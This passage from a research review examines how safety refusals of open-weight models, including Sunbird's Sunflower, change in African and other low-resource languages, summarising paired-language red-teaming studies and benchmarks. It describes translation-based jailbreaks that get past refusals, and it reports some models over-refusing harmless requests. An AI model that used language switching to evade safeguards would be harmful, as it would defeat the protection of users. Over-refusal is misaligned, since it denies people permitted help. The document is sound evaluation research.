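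A newer preview, *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B*, covers 67 African languages and may have started with much less safety training. Its page lists Qwen3.5-9B-Base as the starting point. Alibaba uses "Base" for models that have had pretraining only, so that model probably refused few requests. Sunbird would have had to teach it to refuse in English as well as in Luganda.

For the next stage, continued pretraining, Sunbird's team collected about a billion characters of text and cut it to 750 million by removing duplicates and clutter. The sources included printed books, Bible translations and more than 500 hours of radio talk shows. The team also mixed in conversations of users giving instructions and the model responding, to protect the original instruction tuning. This may have protected refusals too, particularly if some of the conversations contained them, but Akera and colleagues don't mention any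 that did. Sunbird says in *Sunflower-32B* that it filtered harmful content out of the training data. Filtering can reduce what a model learns about harmful subjects, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse requests about them.

In the SFT stage, the team trained the model on 2,347 translation examples and 726 general ones. The wider collection of examples covered translation, question answering, summaries and corrections, creative writing and explanations of local culture. Refusals aren't among the listed categories. The team made only one pass through the data and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. This stage may therefore have weakened the model's existing refusals less than the continued pretraining did.

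Sunbird's model still invented facts and got stuck repeating the same word, so the team used direct preference optimization (DPO). In one training pair, the preferred answer correctly gives the title of Buganda's king as Kabaka, and the rejected answer gives it as Mwami. In others, the rejected answer is a loop of repeated words. Sunbird had the method and the speakers, and could have included harmful requests in Ugandan languages in the same step, with a clear refusal as the preferred answer, but it lacked a set of safety examples.

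Sunbird later added group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. For the 9B preview, the scores reward good translation, factual accuracy, replying in the right language and following instructions, but not safety. Rewarding a model for following instructions could discourage refusals, unless the scoring makes an exception for harmful requests.

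Sunbird could add a filter to its web chat and API without retraining the model, but people who download the weights wouldn't get it. The example code in *Sunflower-14B* includes a system prompt that introduces the model as a multilingual assistant specializing in translation, factual questions and reasoning, but the prompt contains no instruction about harmful requests. A developer could easily add one, though it is unclear how well the model would follow it in Ateso.

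Developers with cheap hardware can download compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely. In *Sunflower-14B-GGUF*, Sunbird warns that some experimental formats are unreliable for translation. Compression that damages translation could also damage refusals, so the results of a safety test on the full model may not apply to its smallest copies.

Speech adds another source of error. In Sunbird's tests, the Gemma version transcribed Luganda with a word error rate of 50%, compared with 16% for Swahili. This rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. Many of the Luganda errors were presumably small, since the character error rate was only 17%. But a filter applied to the transcript could still miss a threat or block a harmless question because one important word was wrong.

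### Safety tests and warnings

Akera and colleagues had volunteers who spoke many of the languages test Sunflower online and in person for ability, safety and bias, then made new training examples to fix the problems the volunteers reported. An online campaign called #breakthesystem also invited people to find failures, mainly poor translations. The volunteers' testing was probably more useful than a machine-translated English test, because they could recognize a bad answer in their own language. But the report doesn't give the number of harmful requests, a refusal rate or a comparison with Qwen, the model Sunflower was built on, so readers can't tell which of the two refuses more often.

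| Release | Starting model | Aims of later training | Refusal or harm test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower-14B | Qwen3-14B | Following instructions, better translation, fewer false or garbled answers | Volunteer checks without scores |
| Sunflower-32B | Qwen3-32B | Following instructions, better translation, fewer false or garbled answers | Volunteer checks without scores |
| Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B, preview | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Translation, factual accuracy, right language, following instructions | None documented |
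| Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B, preview | Gemma 4 E2B, instruction-tuned | Translation, speech, general answers | None documented |

None of the four model cards describes a filter for prompts or answers. People have to log in and accept conditions before downloading the 32B model. That gives Sunbird some record of who has the weights but doesn't change what the model will answer.

Sunbird is franker about accuracy in the cards. It warns that the 14B model can invent facts and shouldn't be the sole decision maker in medical, legal, financial or safety-critical matters. For the two previews, it advises users to have a speaker check output in the weakest languages. This is good advice, but it may be hard to follow in the situation the government describes, where a mother gets health answers in Runyankole. People who use a chatbot because no nurse is available can't easily ask a nurse to check its answer.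 In one of Akera and colleagues' own examples, a parent asks in Rutooro what to do about a child's fever. Sunflower replied with a warning about malaria and advice to give the child plenty of water.

Responsibility also shifts as the model passes from one group to the next. Sunbird tells users that they are responsible for complying with local laws, data protection rules and ethical review. As a small organization, Sunbird can't supervise everyone who downloads its files, but a farming cooperative that installs Sunflower is even less able to test its safety in Lugbara.

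### Reported failures

The clearest reports of language failures involve medical translation. *Rest of World*, which covers technology outside the West, reported in 2026 that machine translation into or out of Tigrinya had confused smallpox with syphilis and gonorrhea with diabetes. In another case, a statement that a patient had received intravenous antibiotics became one about intravenous insecticides. *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the passage from the report that contains these examples. About nine million people speak Tigrinya, in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

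Speakers at the launch of a Global South network for AI safety research described an AI model that had translated a local expression for "waters have broken" as "thrown away water" (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*). A health worker who received that translation might miss the start of labour.

Both accounts are relevant because local developers often use open models for this kind of task, and because the errors are dangerous even when nobody has asked for something harmful. They concern accuracy rather than refusals. Neither account names the system that made the mistake or describes an injury, so they aren't evidence against any particular open model.

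The best outside evidence about Sunflower comes from the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media. Alex Colville of the project reports that it asked Sunflower questions in Luganda, three times each, shortly after the model's launch. The answers on Taiwan's history were balanced, but others followed the Chinese government's line, describing China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics and firmly denying that Xi Jinping is a dictator. This suggests that some of the effects of Alibaba's training of Qwen remained after the training in Ugandan languages. If political framing carried over into Luganda, refusals probably did too, though they may well have carried over to a different degree.

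The question about Ugandan politics is more revealing. Uganda's members of parliament can set their own salaries and are among the highest-paid legislators in the world. According to Colville, Qwen's models describe this as controversial, while Sunflower explained the salaries as a reward for hard work and a way to attract talent. He worries that governments could use such models to control information in languages that large companies neglect. The result is worrying because Uganda's government is a partner in the project, but it is weak evidence of deliberate influence. Colville doesn't specify whether the group questioned Qwen in Luganda or English, and a model trained on little criticism of MPs in Luganda could give the same answer without anyone intending it.

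### Why few reports are weak evidence of safety

The small number of documented incidents is weak evidence of how often these systems cause harm. A case becomes public only if someone recognizes the answer as wrong, connects it to the harm and tells a person who can publish it. Suppose a local chatbot has 100,000 conversations and one in a thousand leads to harm, for a total of 100 cases. If people recognize the chatbot's part in one case in ten and report one in twenty of those, the expected number of reports is 0.5, and the most likely outcome is no reports. These rates are invented, but none seems extreme.

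Several features of these systems make errors less likely to be recognized and reported. Conversations are private. Sunbird points out that errors in low-resource languages are harder for non-speakers to spot, and most engineers at the companies that train the base models don't speak these languages. The people most likely to depend on a chatbot for medical or legal advice also tend to have the least access to a doctor or lawyer who could correct it.

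The institutions that would collect reports may also be weak. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues that safety proposals often assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, and a press and civil society strong enough to expose failures. Elizabeth Orembo of the think tank Research ICT Africa told *Rest of World* that large technology firms concentrate on risks such as deception and bioweapons and pay little attention to language failures or to whether people can seek redress. Companies that have no category for mistranslated diagnoses are unlikely to count them.

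Failures are also hard to trace to their source. Sunflower's base model is public, but JibuDocs' customers may not know which Chinese model they are using. If researchers found that a particular release of Qwen answered harmful requests in Swahili, nobody outside the company could tell whether the finding applied to its product. When Sunbird's volunteers looked for failures in Sunflower, they found that it answered questions about things that don't exist, misunderstood slang, and sometimes replied in Acholi to people who had written in Dhopadhola.

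## Experiments that put the same harmful request in two languages

A researcher can test whether a model's refusals work in Somali by sending it the same harmful request in English and in Somali and comparing the answers. This paired design keeps the model, its settings and the content of the request the same, so a difference between the answers can't arise because one model is stricter than another or because the Somali requests are more dangerous than the English ones.

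Comparing each model with itself across languages also keeps one bad model from distorting the result. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of models that operate software tools, notes that a single model with many violations can raise the average for a language even if the typical model does no worse in that language. Its paired comparison supported a safety gap only for some languages and some instructions.

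Translation is the weak point of this design, and automatic quality scores are not enough to validate it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that its translations into five Indian languages averaged 0.866 out of 1 on a standard automatic measure, but notes that this measures accuracy and fluency, not whether a harmful request is still harmful, which only someone who speaks the language can check.

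According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages in 2023, and the failure rate of GPT-4's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. These results mainly concern OpenAI's hosted models of the time, so they provide little evidence about the models that developers download now.

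### Four open models in Somali

The most informative paired experiment on open-weight models is in Somali. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026), a native Somali speaker, paired 100 harmful English requests from the public collections HarmBench and AdvBench with Somali translations. Dahir sent both versions to four models small enough to run on an ordinary Apple computer, using the same English system prompt, which instructed each model to be helpful, harmless and honest.

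That produced 800 answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each one as refused, complied (harmful compliance) or unclear (deflection). Claude declined to label 34, so Dahir labelled those by hand. Each row below covers the same 100 requests, with the English count before the arrow and the Somali count after it.

| Model | Refused | Refusal gap (points) | Complied | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
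| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 → 7 | 93 | 0 → 12 | 0 → 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 → 5 | 78 | 17 → 4 | 0 → 91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 → 25 | 71 | 4 → 4 | 0 → 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 → 60 | 40 | 0 → 10 | 0 → 30 |

Chance can't explain these gaps. Dahir used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where a model refused in one language and not in the other. If language made no difference, those pairs would split roughly evenly. Gemma, which had the smallest of the four gaps, had 40 such pairs and refused the English version in all of them. The probability of a split that lopsided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁴⁰, or about two in a trillion.

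The gaps in refusal rates greatly overstate the rise in harmful compliance. Subtracting the rise in unclear answers from each gap leaves an increase in harmful compliance of 12 points for Llama (93 − 81) and 10 for Gemma (40 − 30), no change for Qwen (71 − 71) and a decrease of 13 for Aya (78 − 91). Across all four models, refusals fell from 379 in English to 97 in Somali, while harmful compliance rose only from 21 to 30. The other 273 Somali answers were unclear. Some were in the wrong language, and others repeated fragments of Somali or echoed the request.

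The increases for Llama and Gemma are still too large to be luck. Neither model complied with any request in English, so every harmful answer in Somali counts as a change for the worse. The same coin-toss calculation gives a probability of about 1 in 2,000 for Llama and 1 in 500 for Gemma. Llama looks especially weak when unclear answers are excluded, as it refused only 7 of the remaining 19 requests, compared with 60 of 70 for Gemma.

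Dahir also read the 30 harmful Somali answers to see whether they made sense. Nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali, all from Gemma, the model with the smallest refusal gap. The rest were short assertions, broken Somali or technical text with a lot of code. Some of these may have been useful too, since code works regardless of the grammar around it, but Dahir didn't score how dangerous each answer was.

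To check how much Somali the models knew, Dahir gave them 50 harmless Somali requests and labelled the answers personally.

| Model | On-topic answers to harmless requests | Helpful answers to harmless requests | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 62% | 32% | 4% | 60% |
| Aya 23 8B | 22% | 2% | 34% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 2% | 0% | 7% |
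| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 12% | 25% |

Qwen gave no helpful or even on-topic answers, including to ordinary questions, so its 71 unclear answers to harmful requests reveal little about its safety tuning. Aya refused harmless requests far more often than harmful ones, which suggests that something other than harm triggered its refusals. Only Gemma both understood a fair share of the Somali and refused mainly the harmful requests.

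Some features of the experiment may have widened the gaps. Three of the models were compressed copies, and compression may weaken a model's Somali more than its English. The English requests come from well-known collections that may have been in the models' training data, whereas the Somali versions almost certainly were not. The safety instruction was in English, and its effect on the Somali answers is uncertain. Dahir did all the translation and human labelling, and a second Somali speaker might have judged some cases differently.

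The results add little support to the idea that models refuse less often when their tokenizers split words into more tokens. Gemma's tokenizer split Somali the least, at 2.20 tokens per word, and Gemma refused most often. But Aya's tokenizer had the second-lowest rate, at 2.34, and Aya refused least often.

The 81 unclear answers are the main uncertainty for a developer who wants to train Llama 3.1 further on Somali text, because it's impossible to predict from Dahir's counts whether they would turn into refusals or harmful help.

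### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

Nigerian Pidgin is a useful comparison with Somali because it shares many words with English, so models understand more of it. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) sent 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Pidgin. Native speakers scored a sample of 2,160 answers, or about 120 for each model in each language. The results for the four open-weight models follow, in the order English, Yoruba, Pidgin.

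| Model | Refused | Harmful answers | Request understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21%, 0%, 8% | 34%, 11%, 46% | 82%, 8%, 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38%, 0%, 36% | 16%, 31%, 31% | 74%, 31%, 68% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34%, 1%, 27% | 13%, 1%, 28% | 99%, 8%, 87% |
| Aya 101 | 5%, 0%, 4% | 60%, 25%, 48% | 68%, 28%, 52% |

Qwen3 32B, the base for Sunbird's larger Sunflower model, almost never refused requests in Yoruba or gave harmful answers to them, because it understood only 8% of them. In Pidgin it understood most of the requests and gave harmful answers more than twice as often as in English. Judged by the harm rate alone, Qwen would appear safer in Yoruba than in English.

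The refusal gap can also understate the problem. Llama 3.3 70B refused only two percentage points less often in Pidgin than in English, yet its rate of harmful answers nearly doubled, from 16% to 31%. Many of the answers it gave in English when it didn't refuse were harmless anyway, and fewer were harmless in Pidgin.

Safety doesn't always get worse in Yoruba. Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba requests, refused 55% of them and gave harmful answers to 6%, compared with 13% in English. OpenAI's closed GPT-4o mini did worse in Yoruba than in English. Its refusals fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba, and its harmful answers rose from 18% to 41%.

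The comprehension scores need some caution. The scorers judged that GPT-4o mini understood 50% of the English requests but 72% of the Yoruba ones, which is hard to believe. They may have marked some English refusals as failures to understand. If so, the scores are more reliable where refusals are rare, as in Yoruba.

Results for Llama 3.1 8B also depend heavily on how answers are scored. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that the model complied with 82.9% of 572 harmful requests translated into Yoruba, whereas native speakers in Anyanwu and colleagues' study found harmful content in only 11% of its Yoruba answers. The two studies used different requests, but a likelier explanation for the gap is that the higher figure includes many garbled answers, because an automatic classifier labelled the answers after they were translated back into English.

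Other evidence on Llama 3.1 8B fits the lower figure. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, and five to eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The highest rate was 10.7%, in Swahili and Bengali, which is close to Dahir's 12% for Somali. About one in ten therefore seems a better estimate than four in five of how often the model gives harmful help in low-resource languages, at least for direct requests in a single message.

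### A benchmark for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, compared English with four Nigerian languages on a single closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Igala, the smallest of them, has about two million speakers. The benchmark introduces a measure called refusal centroid drift, the share of a model's English refusals that disappears in another language:

$$\text{drift}(L) = 1 - \frac{R_L}{R_{EN}}$$

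Here $R_L$ is the refusal rate in language $L$ and $R_{EN}$ is the rate in English. Despite the name, the measure uses only refusal rates and does not measure the model's internal states. The drift values Faruna reports do not match the formula. They equal $R_{EN} - R_L$, the ordinary refusal gap.

| Language | Refusal rate | Reported drift | Drift by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
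| Yoruba | about 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | about 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | about 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | about 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The larger problem is that LSR changes more than the language. The English requests are blunt, while Faruna wrote the others directly in the local languages and set many of them in stories, folklore or history. A model might refuse a Hausa request less often because of the language, the story or both. Faruna argues that language matters more, but can't show this without a separate refusal rate for English requests with the same framing, which the paper doesn't give.

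With 14 requests per language, one answer moves a rate by seven points. Faruna links the order of the languages to how much text each has online, but the difference between Yoruba and Igbo is smaller than the effect of a single answer. The scoring looks for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so a polite refusal written entirely in Yoruba could count as compliance. Anyanwu and colleagues criticize LSR for its size, its automated scoring and not checking whether the model understood. LSR suggests that Gemini refuses less often when local requests come with local framing, but it doesn't show how much of the drop is due to language.

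### Ten models in 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) makes the widest comparison, covering ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Its bypass rate is the share of requests a model answered safely in English that it then answers unsafely in another language. For example, if a model answers 80 of 100 requests safely in English and gives unsafe answers to 24 of those 80 in Hausa, its bypass rate in Hausa is 24 ÷ 80 = 30%. The other 20 requests don't count because the model had already answered them unsafely in English, so translation didn't cause those failures.

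Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. These figures can overstate the rise in unsafe answers, because the measure ignores requests that got an unsafe answer in English but a safe one in another language. If a model gave unsafe answers to a random 20% of requests in every language, 20% of the requests it answered safely in English would still get an unsafe answer in Hausa, even though language made no difference. Some of Migone's bypass rate may be this kind of noise.

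*The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (Welo Data, 2025), which appears to be an earlier account of the same research, reports that the share of unsafe answers was 20 to 25 percentage points higher outside English for the most affected models, and less than 6 points higher for a group of models that were unsafe in every language. Welo Data used commercial machine translation with human spot checks, and an automated grader labelled more than 210,000 answers as safe or unsafe.

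When a grader can only label answers safe or unsafe, how it labels confused answers can change the result. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, that gave confused answers to about 30% of harmful prompts mixing two languages. The model refused only 66% of the time, but a two-label test would have rated it 96% safe if confused answers counted as safe, and much less safe if they counted as unsafe.

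Welo Data found that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. Niger-Congo languages include Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. If 20% of answers were unsafe in the Indo-European group, roughly 29% to 32% would be unsafe in the other two. The gaps were smaller for Austronesian languages, such as Javanese and Tagalog. Migone cautions that poor translations could explain why some language families look riskier than others across all the models. But the pattern also differed between models, and those differences held up in every check, so translation is unlikely to explain everything.

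Rankings of the models are less trustworthy. Migone calculated the bypass rate with three rules for which requests to count, and nine of the ten models changed rank even though their answers stayed the same. One likely reason is that the measure gives each model its own set of requests. A strict model's set includes borderline requests that it refused in English and could easily get wrong in Hausa, while a lax model's set contains mostly blatantly harmful ones. A slightly lower bypass rate is therefore not a good reason for a developer to choose one model over another.

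Migone has a tie to Welo Data, which sells multilingual evaluation to AI developers. Welo Data's *Global Security Blind Spots* shares its main title and its count of 79 languages with Migone's study. Welo Data (2026) also announced that Migone would present the research at Web Summit Qatar. The company gains customers if developers conclude that English tests aren't enough, so an independent repeat of the study would be valuable, particularly if it included a label for garbled answers.

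### Models that do worse in English

Translation doesn't always make models less safe. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested models from five companies in ten languages, including Thai, Vietnamese, Swahili and Javanese. They collected ten answers to each request, because a model may refuse once and comply the next time. They then estimated the chance of a safe answer with this formula:

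$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_i\,(\theta_j - \beta_i + \delta_{jL} - \gamma_L - \tau_{iL})$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a safe answer, and the left side rises as $p$ rises. Model $j$ has a general level of safety $\theta_j$ and an adjustment $\delta_{jL}$ for language $L$. Request $i$ has a basic difficulty $\beta_i$, language $L$ adds a difficulty $\gamma_L$ to every request, and $\tau_{iL}$ is any extra difficulty specific to this request in this language. The factor $\alpha_i$ reflects how well the request separates safe models from unsafe ones. A simple refusal gap combines most of these effects into one number.

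Of the 61 model configurations, 22 were least safe in English. Many configurations are the same model with different randomness settings, so the 22 represent fewer distinct models. They include all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, which gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Confused answers explained very little of this difference. GPT models were more often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict.

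Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, but severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values. So a few bad translations probably won't create a large average gap in a big test, but they can make one request or category look much more dangerous than it is. Some categories in Dahir's experiment had only ten requests.

Newer open models also differed from one another in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026). Olmo, an American open model, complied with 0% of the HarmBench requests in English and an average of 13.7% in translation, but Llama was most vulnerable in English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with fewer harmful requests but refused 32% to 45% of harmless ones that resembled them. Qwen3.5-27B was among the few models that rarely complied with HarmBench requests and also refused few harmless ones.

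A model's behavior can differ between languages mostly in how often it refuses safe requests. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compared two small models in English and 11 other languages. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of unsafe requests in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen 2.5 7B refused unsafe requests at about the same rate across languages, but it refused 13.0% to 23.7% of safe ones in the other languages, compared with 6.4% in English. Neither result can be used to predict how the models would respond in Hausa or Quechua.

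### From refusal gaps to harm

A well-run paired test can show that changing the language changes what a model does. Estimating harm takes more information, including whether the answer would help anyone do damage. In a mild example from *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Llama 3.1 8B would reproduce song lyrics in English on request but not in Yoruba, because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. Counting this as safe behaviour would raise the model's safety score because its Yoruba is poor.

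Bad translation can hide risk. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), the measured rate of harmful answers rose by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu when human translators replaced Google Translate. The models had apparently looked safer partly because they couldn't understand the machine-translated text, a problem that doesn't arise when people write their own isiZulu. In the same experiments, simply translating a harmful request no longer worked well against the models tested, which included GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, so large failures in small open models may not occur in larger ones.

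Paired tests also can't show how often people make harmful requests, or whether they could find the same information elsewhere. If a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 100 test requests in Somali, that doesn't mean 10% of Somali conversations are dangerous, because most people never make such requests. Requests translated from English collections reflect the worries of the people who compiled them. A Somali speaker trying to stir up a local conflict would probably mention clans, places and grievances that those collections leave out.

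## Tests built with native speakers

Native speakers can add local subjects that English test sets leave out, phrase requests as people really would, and catch translations that change a request's meaning. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that translated English tests represent culturally rooted harms poorly.

For *IndoSafety* (2025), Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues checked a sample of machine-translated requests from two English safety collections. One collection read badly in Indonesian, and the other was full of people and institutions that Indonesians wouldn't mention. A native speaker edited both, replacing American social security numbers with Indonesia's NIK identity number and a reference to Africans with one to Papuans.

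### TukaBench's three kinds of request

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in English and seven African languages: Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, isiXhosa and Yoruba. Two of its three main sets of harmful requests are based on the same 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public English collection. The translated set keeps their Western details, while the adapted set uses African names and institutions instead. For example, an adapted request about exam cheating mentions Uganda's national school exams.

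The local set has 343 requests on subjects such as mobile-money fraud, mob justice and regional conflicts. People in Nigeria wrote them in English, without seeing JailbreakBench, so that they wouldn't copy its style. Native speakers of each language then corrected a machine translation and changed the local details, for example replacing a Nigerian city with a Kenyan one in the Swahili version. The requests are therefore probably more local for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba speakers than for Amharic or isiXhosa speakers, who might have thought of different harms.

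OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labelled each answer as a refusal, harmful compliance or deflection, and matched the majority label of native speakers about two-thirds of the time. The table shows the results for open-weight models that received the requests as written. The English rate is before the arrow, and the average for six African languages (excluding isiXhosa) is after it.

| Model | Developer's country | Refused (%) | Harmful compliance (%) | Deflected (%) |
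|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | China | 90.7 → 77.3 | 5.4 → 7.9 | 3.9 → 14.8 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | China | 83.0 → 61.1 | 11.4 → 18.5 | 5.6 → 20.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 79.1 → 60.1 | 17.1 → 21.9 | 3.8 → 18.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | US | 64.8 → 75.5 | 26.1 → 15.6 | 9.1 → 8.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | US | 81.9 → 68.8 | 15.4 → 16.6 | 2.7 → 14.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 93.4 → 68.4 | 4.7 → 10.7 | 1.9 → 20.9 |
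| Average, calculated from the rows above | | 82.2 → 68.5 | 13.4 → 15.2 | 4.5 → 16.3 |

Refusals fell by nearly 14 points on average, but harmful compliance rose by only about 2, because deflections made up the rest. The rise in compliance was small largely because of Gemma 3, which was much safer in African languages than in English. Without it, average harmful compliance rises from 10.8% to 15.1%. These models are larger and newer than the four that Dahir tested in Somali, and their refusals hold up far better, though they still mostly fall.

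Newer models aren't always safer in African languages. Akinode and colleagues report that newer generations fail less, but their evidence comes mainly from closed models from OpenAI and xAI. Google's open models don't fit this pattern. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, harmful compliance fell from 26.1% to 15.4% in English but rose slightly on average in African languages such as Hausa and Igbo, from 15.6% to 16.6%.

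Results also differ widely between languages, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek refused all 100 translated requests in English, 88 in Swahili, 75 in Hausa and 53 in Yoruba. With 100 requests per language, small differences could be due to chance, but the gap between Swahili and Yoruba is too large for that.

Amharic had the most deflections on the local set. Akinode and colleagues suggest this is because tokenizers split the Ge'ez script into many pieces, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the translated set uses the same script. DeepSeek deflected 40% of the local Amharic requests but only 10% of the translated ones, a lower rate than for translated requests in Chichewa or Yoruba. Something about the local requests, perhaps their Nigerian origin or the way people adapted them for Ethiopia, seems to have made them hard for the model to interpret.

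TukaBench also includes 100 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. DeepSeek apparently refused 48% of them in English and an average of 39% in six African languages. These figures look too high. The published instructions for the judge describe the user's request as harmful, and if the judge received the same instructions for the harmless set, it may have mislabelled ordinary answers. DeepSeek's deflection rate in the African languages also suggests mislabelling. The rate was 32% for harmless requests and only 11% for the translated harmful ones, even though a model that understands a harmful request should usually understand a harmless one on the same subject.

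### Does local content raise the risk?

Akinode and colleagues argue that culturally grounded requests expose more failures than translated ones, so tests that rely on translation underestimate the risk. Culturally grounded requests do expose more failures in English, but the evidence for African languages is mixed. The table shows harmful compliance for the two open models with detailed results. The figures for African languages are averages calculated across all seven.

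| Requests | DeepSeek 3.2, English | DeepSeek 3.2, African | Difference (points) | Llama 4 Maverick, English | Llama 4 Maverick, African | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 0.0% | 19.3% | 19.3 | 7.0% | 18.3% | 11.3 |
| Adapted | 12.0% | 20.3% | 8.3 | 21.0% | 22.6% | 1.6 |
| Local | 22.2% | 19.8% | −2.4 | 23.3% | 21.8% | −1.5 |

DeepSeek complied with about 20% of harmful requests in African languages, whether the requests were translated or adapted to local content. In English, its compliance rose from 0% to 22% with the adapted requests, which closed the gap between the languages. Llama shows nearly the same pattern. For some closed models, however, local content did raise the risk in African languages. GPT-4o's average compliance in those languages rose from 15% on translated requests to 28% on adapted ones.

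DeepSeek's perfect English score on the translated set may partly reflect familiarity with JailbreakBench. Dahir's experiment used similar public collections, so its English refusals may partly reflect familiarity too. Adding a Ugandan exam or a Nigerian pension scheme makes a request less familiar. Many Africans use chatbots in English, and a model with a high refusal rate on a standard English test may not protect them when they write about local matters.

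To make the local set harder, the researchers also ran the English drafts through GPT-5.2 and removed those it easily refused. This selects requests that are difficult to recognize as harmful in English, which would raise English compliance and shrink the language gap even if local content had no effect. Filtering can't explain why DeepSeek's gap fell from 19 points to 8 on the adapted set, which they didn't filter. But the adapted requests contain more detail than the originals, so they differ in more than their setting. The local set also has a different mix of harms, with 59% of its requests about physical harm or fraud.

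In the seven African languages, DeepSeek deflected an average of 12% of translated requests, 25% of adapted ones and 26% of local ones. Harmful compliance may have stayed level only because the model understood fewer of the requests with local content.

One version of the local set mixes each language except isiXhosa with English, as many bilingual Africans do in conversation. It gives some idea of how models behave when they understand more. DeepSeek's deflections fell by 9.1 points compared with the unmixed version, while harmful compliance rose by only 0.7, so refusals made up nearly all the difference. Llama, gpt-oss and both Gemma models also deflected less without complying more. Qwen was the exception, deflecting about 21 points more often. This suggests that better comprehension may not turn confused answers into harmful ones, as some developers fear. However, the English words may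 themselves have triggered refusals learned in English, which further training on Hausa text wouldn't do.

### AfriGuard's scores for answers

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) covers ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. The researchers started with ten categories of harm, drawn from existing tests, company policies, work on African AI policy and meetings with two experts on AI governance in Africa. They then used xAI's Grok 3 to write about 500 scenarios for each language, set in countries where people speak it. They chose Grok partly because other models refused to write about sensitive subjects.

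For each scenario, Grok wrote two harmless and two harmful requests. One Swahili scenario concerns fraudsters who pose as aid agencies helping refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In a harmless request, the user asks how to register a charity there legally, and in a harmful one, the user asks for help with the fraud. The requests share a setting to test whether a model responds to the user's intent or only to alarming words.

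Native speakers mainly checked this material instead of writing it. Three people per language rated each scenario for plausibility and cultural authenticity, labelled the requests as safe or unsafe, and reviewed the machine translations. At least 98% of ratings were good in nine languages, but only about 85% in Wolof. The threshold was generous, since three out of five counted as good. Speakers can reject implausible scenarios, but they can't easily spot common local harms that are missing from the ones Grok generated.

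GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers for safety and language quality. The safety score also covers harmless requests, so an unjustified refusal lowers it. Because the score is graded, 68.5 doesn't mean that 68.5% of answers were safe.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
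| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.6 | 70.0 | 39.7 | 68.0 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 24.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

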